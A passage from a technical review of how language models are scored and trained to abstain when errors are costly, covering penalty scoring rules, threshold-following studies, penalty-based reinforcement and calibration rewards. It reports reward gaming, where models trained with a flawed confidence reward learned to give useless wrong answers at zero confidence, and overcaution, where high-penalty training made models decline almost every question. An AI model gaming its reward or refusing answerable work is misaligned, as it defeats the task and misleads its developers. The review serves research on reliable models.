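The claims about the 123 libraries are easier to understand but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 tests, run on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. Each proof establishes that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). This would reassure someone worried about attacks that exploit memory errors. But unless the test included an assertion about the output, a decompression library could meet this standard and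 still always produce the wrong file, so the proof would not reassure someone who needs to restore a backup.

Software outside the proof can also fail. A programmer writing on kirancodes.me fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the software that supports Lean programs as they run. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so a reader who sees only that label doesn't know what has been established.

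Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the mismatched OpenAI files support their point. Matching support to the cost of an error depends on the same decision. For the 123 libraries, developers had written tests for the failures that worried them, so Anthropic and Theorem already had claims to prove. Few everyday questions come with anything similar. A formal proof could show that a drug dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but a doctor would still have to confirm that the formula suits the patient and that the weight is right.

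## Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer

When a model has neither a good source nor a sound derivation, the best response may be to abstain, but whether it does depends partly on how developers grade it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing, and proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds a test of four leading models. Two later studies looked for the same response to a stated penalty in cheaper and smaller models and found very little of it.

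### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. A model that has a 1 in 365 chance of naming a stranger's birthday correctly earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

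They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

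The theory also explains why there are so many facts that models can only guess. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a well-calibrated model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers who select models by accuracy would favor models that guess instead.

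This account is plausible, but grading is unlikely to be the only cause. Naboulsi's study found that fabricated citations increased most when models learned to imitate example answers, a stage that uses no scores.

### The scoring rule

In the 2025 proposal, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's probability of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

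*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right is greater than *t*. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 80% likely to be right.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
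|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The *Nature* version gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *q* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should again answer only when *q* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, our 80% model earns 0.8 by answering and 0.9 by abstaining. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this version into the earlier one without changing which choice is better. Kalai and colleagues used the *Nature* version in their experiment because they consider it easier to understand.

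An operator can work out the threshold *t* from the stakes. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, *t* is *k*/(1 + *k*). For example, if a right answer saves the reader $50 and a wrong one costs them $450, *k* is 9 and *t* is 0.9.

That calculation assumes that the reader acts on the answer without checking it. Suppose the answer comes with a quote, and comparing the two catches 90% of errors before they do harm. The average cost of a wrong answer falls from $450 to $45, and the threshold falls to about 0.47, or slightly more once we count the reader's time. A model that can attach good support should therefore answer some questions it would otherwise have to decline. The experiments in this section all asked for answers without sources, so models didn't have that option.

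A threshold of 0 means the model should guess freely, which is reasonable when errors are harmless. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of SimpleQA, calls the exercise "a guessing game, not a test" and says wrong answers carry no penalty.

### How four frontier models responded

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, stating thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table shows their scores converted to the penalty scale, where declining every question scores 0.

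| Model | No rule stated, scored at *t* = 0.5 | Rule stated, *t* = 0.5 | Rule stated, *t* = 0.75 | Rule stated, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score at a threshold of 0.5. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

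The scores at 0.9 also imply an upper limit on the accuracy of the answers. Each wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model can score −1.01 only if at most 80% of the answers it gives are right, and −1.50 only if at most 75% are. A model that answered only when it really was more than 90% likely to be right would be right more than 90% of the time. We can't tell from these scores whether the models may have overestimated their chances or estimated them well and failed to apply the threshold.

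The experiment was mainly meant to compare ways of grading. The researchers tried a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no rule stated, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the method raised every model's score at every threshold. The comparison at a threshold of 0 is less convincing because the researchers replaced the method there with one that picks the better of the two answers.

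Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes one of the tested models, GPT-5, although it doesn't do especially well on the test. The authors acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

### Stating the penalty without the threshold

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty but not how confident they should be before answering. Their test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts up to 100 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. Each model also stated its confidence.

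The experiment tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of questions: school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but this was appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right.

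The researchers then calculated what would have happened if a program outside the model had decided whether to answer. The program withholds the answer if the model's stated confidence is below the threshold for that penalty. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the outside threshold |
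|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues divided each score by one more than the penalty, so a score of −0.52 means the model got roughly half of the questions wrong.

The outside threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but none reached 0, the score for declining every question. Much of the gain came from giving fewer answers. GPT-5-nano was only 51% confident on average, and a penalty of 10 requires 91%, so the program withheld nearly all of the model's answers. Qwen3-Next was 94% confident on average and mostly wrong, so many of its errors passed the threshold. An outside threshold makes the model's confidence affect the decision, but it can't correct that confidence.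 On the science questions, where the models were better calibrated, three of the ten scored slightly above 0.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, which made almost no difference. They conclude that models can express uncertainty but do not act on it. They acknowledge, however, that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever estimate its decision depends on. The samples were also fairly small, with 128 questions per penalty on two of the three tests, and most of the models were cheaper versions of their developers' best models.

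### Naming the option to abstain

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a paper by a single independent researcher, separates the two effects.

The main experiments used twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages of post-training each. Moon asked them short factual questions and stated the rule in the wording from *Nature*. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions that the models declined.

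| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention had little room to rise because 93% of questions were already declined at 0.5. But four other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

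Other small changes in wording mattered more than the value of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. With no threshold, a sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know" produced a rate of 55%.

Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 has in effect put its chance of being right at 50% or less, so it should not answer the same question at 0.75. Without the extra line, the models made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, and OLMo 3's final version did so on 40%. Reading a different threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances, which would make some of these reversals less irrational than they look.

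A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model adjusts to the stakes. A medical service could add a line about abstaining to its prompt, see refusals rise to 90%, and still have a model that treats a question about a dose the same way as one about a film.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of its chances of being correct. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt gave the model a question, its earlier answer, a stated probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

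Moon measured how much the threshold changed the choice between answering and abstaining in the cases where it should, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it. The twelve versions averaged 0.037. The final version of OLMo 3 did best, with 0.09. As the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability at which that version became more likely to answer than to abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68.

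Some of the models may have discounted the probability they were given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the stated figure. When Moon removed the question and described only an unnamed quiz answer, the average rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. Those models can evidently do some of the comparison in the abstract, but largely don't when they are shown a real answer.

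Two larger models show a similar gap. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, even with the question present. But when they had to decide whether to answer questions themselves, with the line about abstaining included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon also tried a more careful version of RiskEval's outside threshold. The model first answers every question. In a new conversation, the model labels its answer "true" or "false", and a program reads the probability of "true". These raw probabilities are too high, so the program corrects them using questions whose answers Moon had already graded. For example, if answers with a raw probability of 95% are right 70% of the time, the program treats 95% as 70%. The program then releases the answer only if the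 corrected probability is above *t*.

The table compares this method with the line about abstaining, again averaged over the twelve versions. Each gain is how much higher the method scored on the *Nature* scale than declining every question would. The last column shows the gain from answering exactly the questions the model would get right.

| Threshold | Share answered, outside threshold | Share of those right | Gain, outside threshold | Gain, extra line | Gain, perfect choice |
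|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | −0.005 | 0.047 |

Here the share of questions answered falls as the threshold rises, because the program applies the rule mechanically. At a threshold of 0.5, this method is clearly better than relying on the extra line. At 0.75, the difference could be chance, and the method gains only a tenth of what a perfect choice would. With models this weak, the outside threshold therefore helps least when high stakes require a high threshold.

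The correction also has to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be used on. Moon used questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program released 29% of answers and scored worse than if it had declined every question. When fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious, which did much less harm. An operator who tunes a threshold on easy questions and then applies it to hard ones will release too many wrong answers without any warning from the system.

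Fitting the correction takes a moderate number of graded questions. For the released OLMo 3 model at a threshold of 0.75, the correction beat declining every question when it was fitted on 200 graded questions, but not on 100. A hospital or law firm could grade that many of its own questions, but would have to repeat the work when its questions or its model changed.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

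Moon then trained the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to make the decision itself. The training set had 2,276 trivia questions, each shown with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was the model's own answer if that answer's corrected probability of being right was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained a second version on the same questions with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

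| Stated threshold | Share answered after training on two thresholds | Share answered after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. Its training data did not include 0.3. Only 3% of its training examples at 0.9 had an answer as the target, so it may have learned little more than to answer some questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9.

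The second version answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it had not seen, and at 0.4 and 0.6 it scored better than it would have by declining every question. It still failed a test Moon set in advance, mainly because its decisions at a new threshold matched the outside threshold's decisions at the same value no better than those at a neighbouring value. That is a stricter standard than most operators need. But this version also saw more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not be due to the extra thresholds.

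More seriously, both versions failed when asked for a short reply. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the first version went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 to answering about 93%. The second version also went back to answering 93%. Users often ask for short replies, so the safeguard is of little use if such a request removes it.

Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately, so that a program could apply the threshold. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% for almost every answer. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, learning to make the decision itself raised its score on the penalty scale from −0.05 to 0.09. That result comes from one run and 500 questions, but it suggests that not all small models fail as OLMo 3 did.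 Moon trained the models to imitate examples, but developers can instead build the penalty into the reward.

### Why the results differ

The frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, while the models in the other two studies barely reacted. The wording of the rule can't explain the difference from Moon's models. When Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified with the wording from *Nature*, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 changed their abstention by between −3 and +1.5 points. The frontier models must have been responding to the number in Kalai and colleagues' prompt, because nothing else in it changed between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Moon's finding about the line "I abstain" therefore can't explain the increase.

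Capability is the most likely explanation. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But RiskEval's results somewhat conflict with this explanation. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did not respond to penalties of up to 100 points, though they are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model.

RiskEval's task may have been harder because its models had to turn a penalty into a threshold before applying it, while the *Nature* prompt stated the threshold directly. Kalai and colleagues report that a small trial with penalties in place of abstention rewards gave similar results, but their example of the penalty wording also states the threshold. Running RiskEval's models with the *Nature* wording would be an easy way to test this explanation, but nobody has done it.

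Earlier work that Moon summarises supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not as many as they should have. The models made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models declined more questions at higher thresholds, but that the rate at which they declined was poorly matched to the threshold. For example, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

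Strong models therefore seem to adjust in the right direction when given an explicit threshold, but by far too little when the penalty for an error is high. Newer models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested are several releases old. Until someone shows that they do, an operator who needs a threshold of 0.9 should apply it outside the model and check the results on graded questions from the same field.

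## Training models to answer differently as errors cost more

A penalty stated in a prompt may have little effect if the model learned in training that wrong guesses go unpenalized. Developers can instead build the penalty into the reward, so that the model learns when an answer is worth the risk. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

The first experiment tested whether a prompt alone could make models abstain more as the penalty for errors rose. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered 1,273 medical exam questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "I don't know". The prompt stated either no penalty or a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. No model chose "I don't know" under any of the five prompts, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong.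 On harder science questions, some models did abstain more as the penalty rose, and GPT-4o's abstention rate went from 5% with no penalty to 21% at 100 points. On one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested adjust to the penalty somewhat more.

### A reward with three values

Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Reinforced Hesitation gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the model's chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is the threshold *t* from the previous section written in terms of *λ*. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same model for each penalty.

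The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,538 hard competition problems from the MATH collection.

| Penalty *λ* | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
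| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors per 100 problems but lost 19 right answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The refusals were selective. The model trained without a penalty was right only 34% of the time on the problems that the *λ* = 1 model usually declined, and 75% of the time on those that the *λ* = 10 model declined. Declining the latter is still correct under a penalty of 10, because 75% is below the 91% threshold, but most of the withheld answers would have been right.

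High penalties can also destabilise training. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but only about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything.

Medicine is a harder test because the model has to know facts. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on short medical questions, then tested it on similar questions and on the exam questions that the 11 models had never declined to answer.

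| Penalty *λ* | Short questions answered | Of those, right | Exam questions answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |

The caution carried over to the longer exam questions, which describe a patient's case. But with a penalty of 10, the model declined to answer more than 99% of both kinds of question. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, at which a model like this one would answer almost nothing. Training a weak model for high stakes mostly makes it decline to answer, so a medical service would need a model that gets more questions right, or one that supports its answers well enough for a doctor to check them.

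### Combining the cautious and the bold

Models trained at different penalties can be combined. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a cascade, in which each question goes first to the most cautious model. If that model declines to answer, the question passes to the next most cautious, and so on until one answers. On the MATH problems, the full cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91.1% right, with about ten times as many attempts.

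The full cascade is a poor choice when errors are serious, because the model most willing to risk a wrong answer comes last and 10% of the final answers are wrong. But the cascade also helps identify which answers to check. We can estimate from the published totals how reliable each model's answers are on the questions that reach it.

| Model that answered | Share of problems | Share of its answers that were right |
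|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 10 | 66% | 96% |
| *λ* = 5 | 22% | 88% |
| *λ* = 2 | 5% | 83% |
| *λ* = 1 | 2% | 75% |
| *λ* = 0 | 5% | 32% |

An operator could stop the cascade early for serious questions and let it run for casual ones, or the system could tell the reader which model answered. In the first section's example, an error costs $500 and a $50 check catches 90% of errors, so checking saves money on average when more than 11% of answers are wrong. A reader who knew which model answered would accept the first model's answers and check the rest, about a third of the total.

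### Why one model told the penalty does worse

Keeping five separate models is awkward, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on the MATH problems. Each prompt stated a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the reward used the same penalty. The rate at which the model declined to answer rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

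One reason is that a model can do fairly well in this training while ignoring the stated penalty. The five penalties average 3.6, so a model that treats every prompt alike scores the same on average as it would under a fixed penalty of 3.6. Training can settle on that strategy before the model learns to use the stated penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one told the penalty in each prompt.

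*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) identifies another obstacle to this kind of training, which samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the others. The paper's reward for a threshold *t* is 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference between them is one point at any threshold, so if every sampled response is an answer, the threshold has no effect on what the model learns. It matters only when the sample includes both answers and abstentions. In Mohamadi and colleagues' version, the difference grows with the penalty, but a sample without abstentions still doesn't train the model to choose between answering and abstaining.

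Terven and colleagues ran twelve training runs on Qwen3-14B to test such choices. When the reward followed the stated threshold, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on new trivia questions by 2.0 points. When the prompt stated the threshold but the reward ignored it, the same increase lowered coverage by 2.2 points. Each run used only 504 questions and results varied a lot between runs, so a larger effort might succeed. Moon's model trained on four thresholds varied its coverage widely, although a request for a short reply undid the effect.

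### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can avoid the problem by training the model to state an accurate confidence and leaving the threshold to a program. The usual reward for this builds on the Brier score, which measures how far a stated probability is from the outcome. A model that states confidence *c* earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² when its answer is right and −*c*² when it is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and says so. Its reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it is right and −0.7² = −0.49 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Stating 90% or 50% instead would lower the average to 0.45, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

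The 1 at the start of the formula is essential. Without it, the same honest model averages −0.21, while a model that deliberately answers wrong with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without the 1, and its accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.03% on all four of their question sets. A logarithmic reward with the same flaw had the same result, and these models learned to give useless answers while accurately reporting almost no confidence in them.

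Subtler versions of the flaw do damage that is harder to notice. If the confidence part of the reward counts double, the model earns more reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. On questions with some of the source documents missing, accuracy under this reward was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when only correctness was rewarded. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another, so a developer who tested only on the second set would have missed the problem. With the standard version of the reward, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

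The standard Brier reward equals twice the average of Terven and colleagues' reward over every threshold from 0 to 1, for a model that answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. Training on it therefore prepares a model for all levels of stakes at once. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from a fixed bonus for being right, any reward that gives the model no reason to give up differs from this one only in how much weight it puts on each threshold. A developer who cares mainly about serious errors could put more weight on high thresholds. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards does so, but it lowered accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

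Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own on the MATH problems. They trained one model with a Brier reward and had a program withhold its answers when its confidence was below each threshold. For penalties up to 5, the two approaches' scores differed by at most 5 points per 100 problems. At a penalty of 10, both gave fewer than 3 wrong answers per 100 problems, but the Brier model gave 43 right answers and the model trained for that penalty gave 63.

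Part of that gap comes from a threshold set too high. At a penalty of 10, the Brier model would have scored 23 points instead of 17 if the program had used the lower threshold meant for a penalty of 5. Correcting the stated confidence on graded questions, as Moon did, might therefore close about a third of the gap. The rest could reflect better answers as well as better refusals. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates these two effects by comparing methods at equal coverage.

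### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector to choose which answers to release. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and a program marked them right or wrong. A copy of the model with a small set of added parameters then learned to predict those marks from the question and answer. The researchers used 500 further questions to correct its estimates, and a program released an answer only if the estimate was above the threshold.

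On new trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using the selector instead of the original model's corrected confidence raised coverage from 20% to 31%. It also lowered the share of released answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. The difference was largest at 0.85, where the original confidence released 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released 21%, and 89% of the answers the selector released were right. Training a selector took about 40 minutes, compared with two hours for each reinforcement learning run.

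The selector did not transfer well to a second set of factual questions. Only 66% of the answers it released at a threshold of 0.85 were right, so declining every question would have scored better. The automatic marking was somewhat too strict, but correcting the marks on the 150 responses that a person reviewed didn't change either conclusion.

A selector can also act before the answer is finished. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attach a small network that reads the model's internal state as it writes and estimates the model's chance of success. The system stops when that estimate falls below a value the operator sets for abstaining, which can be changed for each question. On olympiad mathematics, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the system stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler methods.

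### Cheap checks first, expensive checks where needed

These systems choose only between answering and declining. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, add the option of a better check. A cheap verifier, such as a model's score, rates every answer, and an expensive one, such as a person, is available when needed. They prove that if the cheap score is an accurate probability, the best policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the expensive verifier.

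The thresholds depend on the stakes. Suppose the expensive check costs $50 and is always right, and rejecting a correct answer wastes $100 of work.

| Loss if an error gets through | Reject | Pay for the check | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |
| $500 | Below 50% | 50% to 90% | Above 90% |
| $50,000 | Below 50% | 50% to 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

In practice, scores are seldom accurate probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm learns its thresholds as it runs. The operator sets limits on the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds after each expensive check. It also sends a few randomly chosen confident cases to the expensive verifier, because the errors it accepts would otherwise go undetected.

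On small Sudoku puzzles, using the resource-intensive check at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.3 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks, and the lightweight score alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight score was less decisive. It got 60% right with 2 checks per problem, while checking every step got 63.5% right with 2.8.

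Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses only the cheap score and ignores what the question is about. Its error limits apply to the average over all questions, so a system could stay within them by making very few mistakes about film trivia and many about drug doses. Running the algorithm separately for each type of question, with stricter limits for the dangerous ones, would be a simple improvement. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap verifiers with different prices, and reports better accuracy at lower cost than with any one of them. But its system also balances accuracy against cost the same way for every question.

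### Support that grows with the stakes

All of these methods change whether the reader gets an answer. No published model appears to have been trained to attach more support, such as a second quote or a fuller derivation, where an error would do more harm. Existing work provides some of what that training would need.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system that retrieves evidence, comes close to having an adjustable level of support. Its reward includes a weight on faithfulness to the evidence. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 raised its evidence score from 59 to 83 out of 100 and left accuracy at about 75%. Raising it to 1 added fewer than 4 points to the evidence score, but the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point. The developers chose 0.5 for every question. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*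 (2026) trains a model to attach quotes to each regulatory requirement and also uses one fixed weight.

Other medical systems are trained with more weight on some errors than others, but they aren't trained to give more support for claims where an error would do more harm. *RadHiera* (2025) trains a model to write radiology reports and gives more weight to critical findings such as a collapsed lung. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) weights its penalties for false claims by how much meaning each claim carries, not by how much harm it could do. A developer could borrow a scale of harm from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice that counts mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1 : 8 : 24. The ratio is somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers chose it because it gave stable rankings of models.

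Models also don't yet match people's views on which claims need a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), all 11 models were less likely than people to select a sentence for citation if it named a person, though Claude was very close. That study sorts sentences by type, which is at best a rough guide to harm.

A reward for matching support to the stakes could be derived directly from the check-or-trust rule. In the first section's example, a quote saves the reader nothing when $50 is at stake, $19.50 at $500 and $47 at $50,000. If producing the quote costs $1, a reward equal to the saving minus the cost would be −$1, $18.50 and $46, so the model would learn to leave the quote out only in the first case. Training would probably run into the same difficulties as with stated penalties. The model could learn to give every question the same average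 amount of support, and if every response in a sample had a quote, it would learn nothing from that sample about when to quote. Training separate versions for low and high stakes would be a sensible first experiment.

### Misjudged and misstated stakes

Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of the MATH models under penalties it had not trained for, which gives some idea of how much a wrong estimate of the stakes lowers a model's score. A model that got every problem right would score 1.

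| True penalty | Model trained at 0 | Model trained at 1 | Model trained at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

A model that ignores a penalty of 10 scores disastrously, but one that treats it as 1 still gets more than half of the achievable score. Treating a penalty of 1 as 10 loses slightly more than the reverse, because the model withholds so many right answers. A rough estimate of the penalty is therefore enough, as long as it reflects that something serious is at stake.

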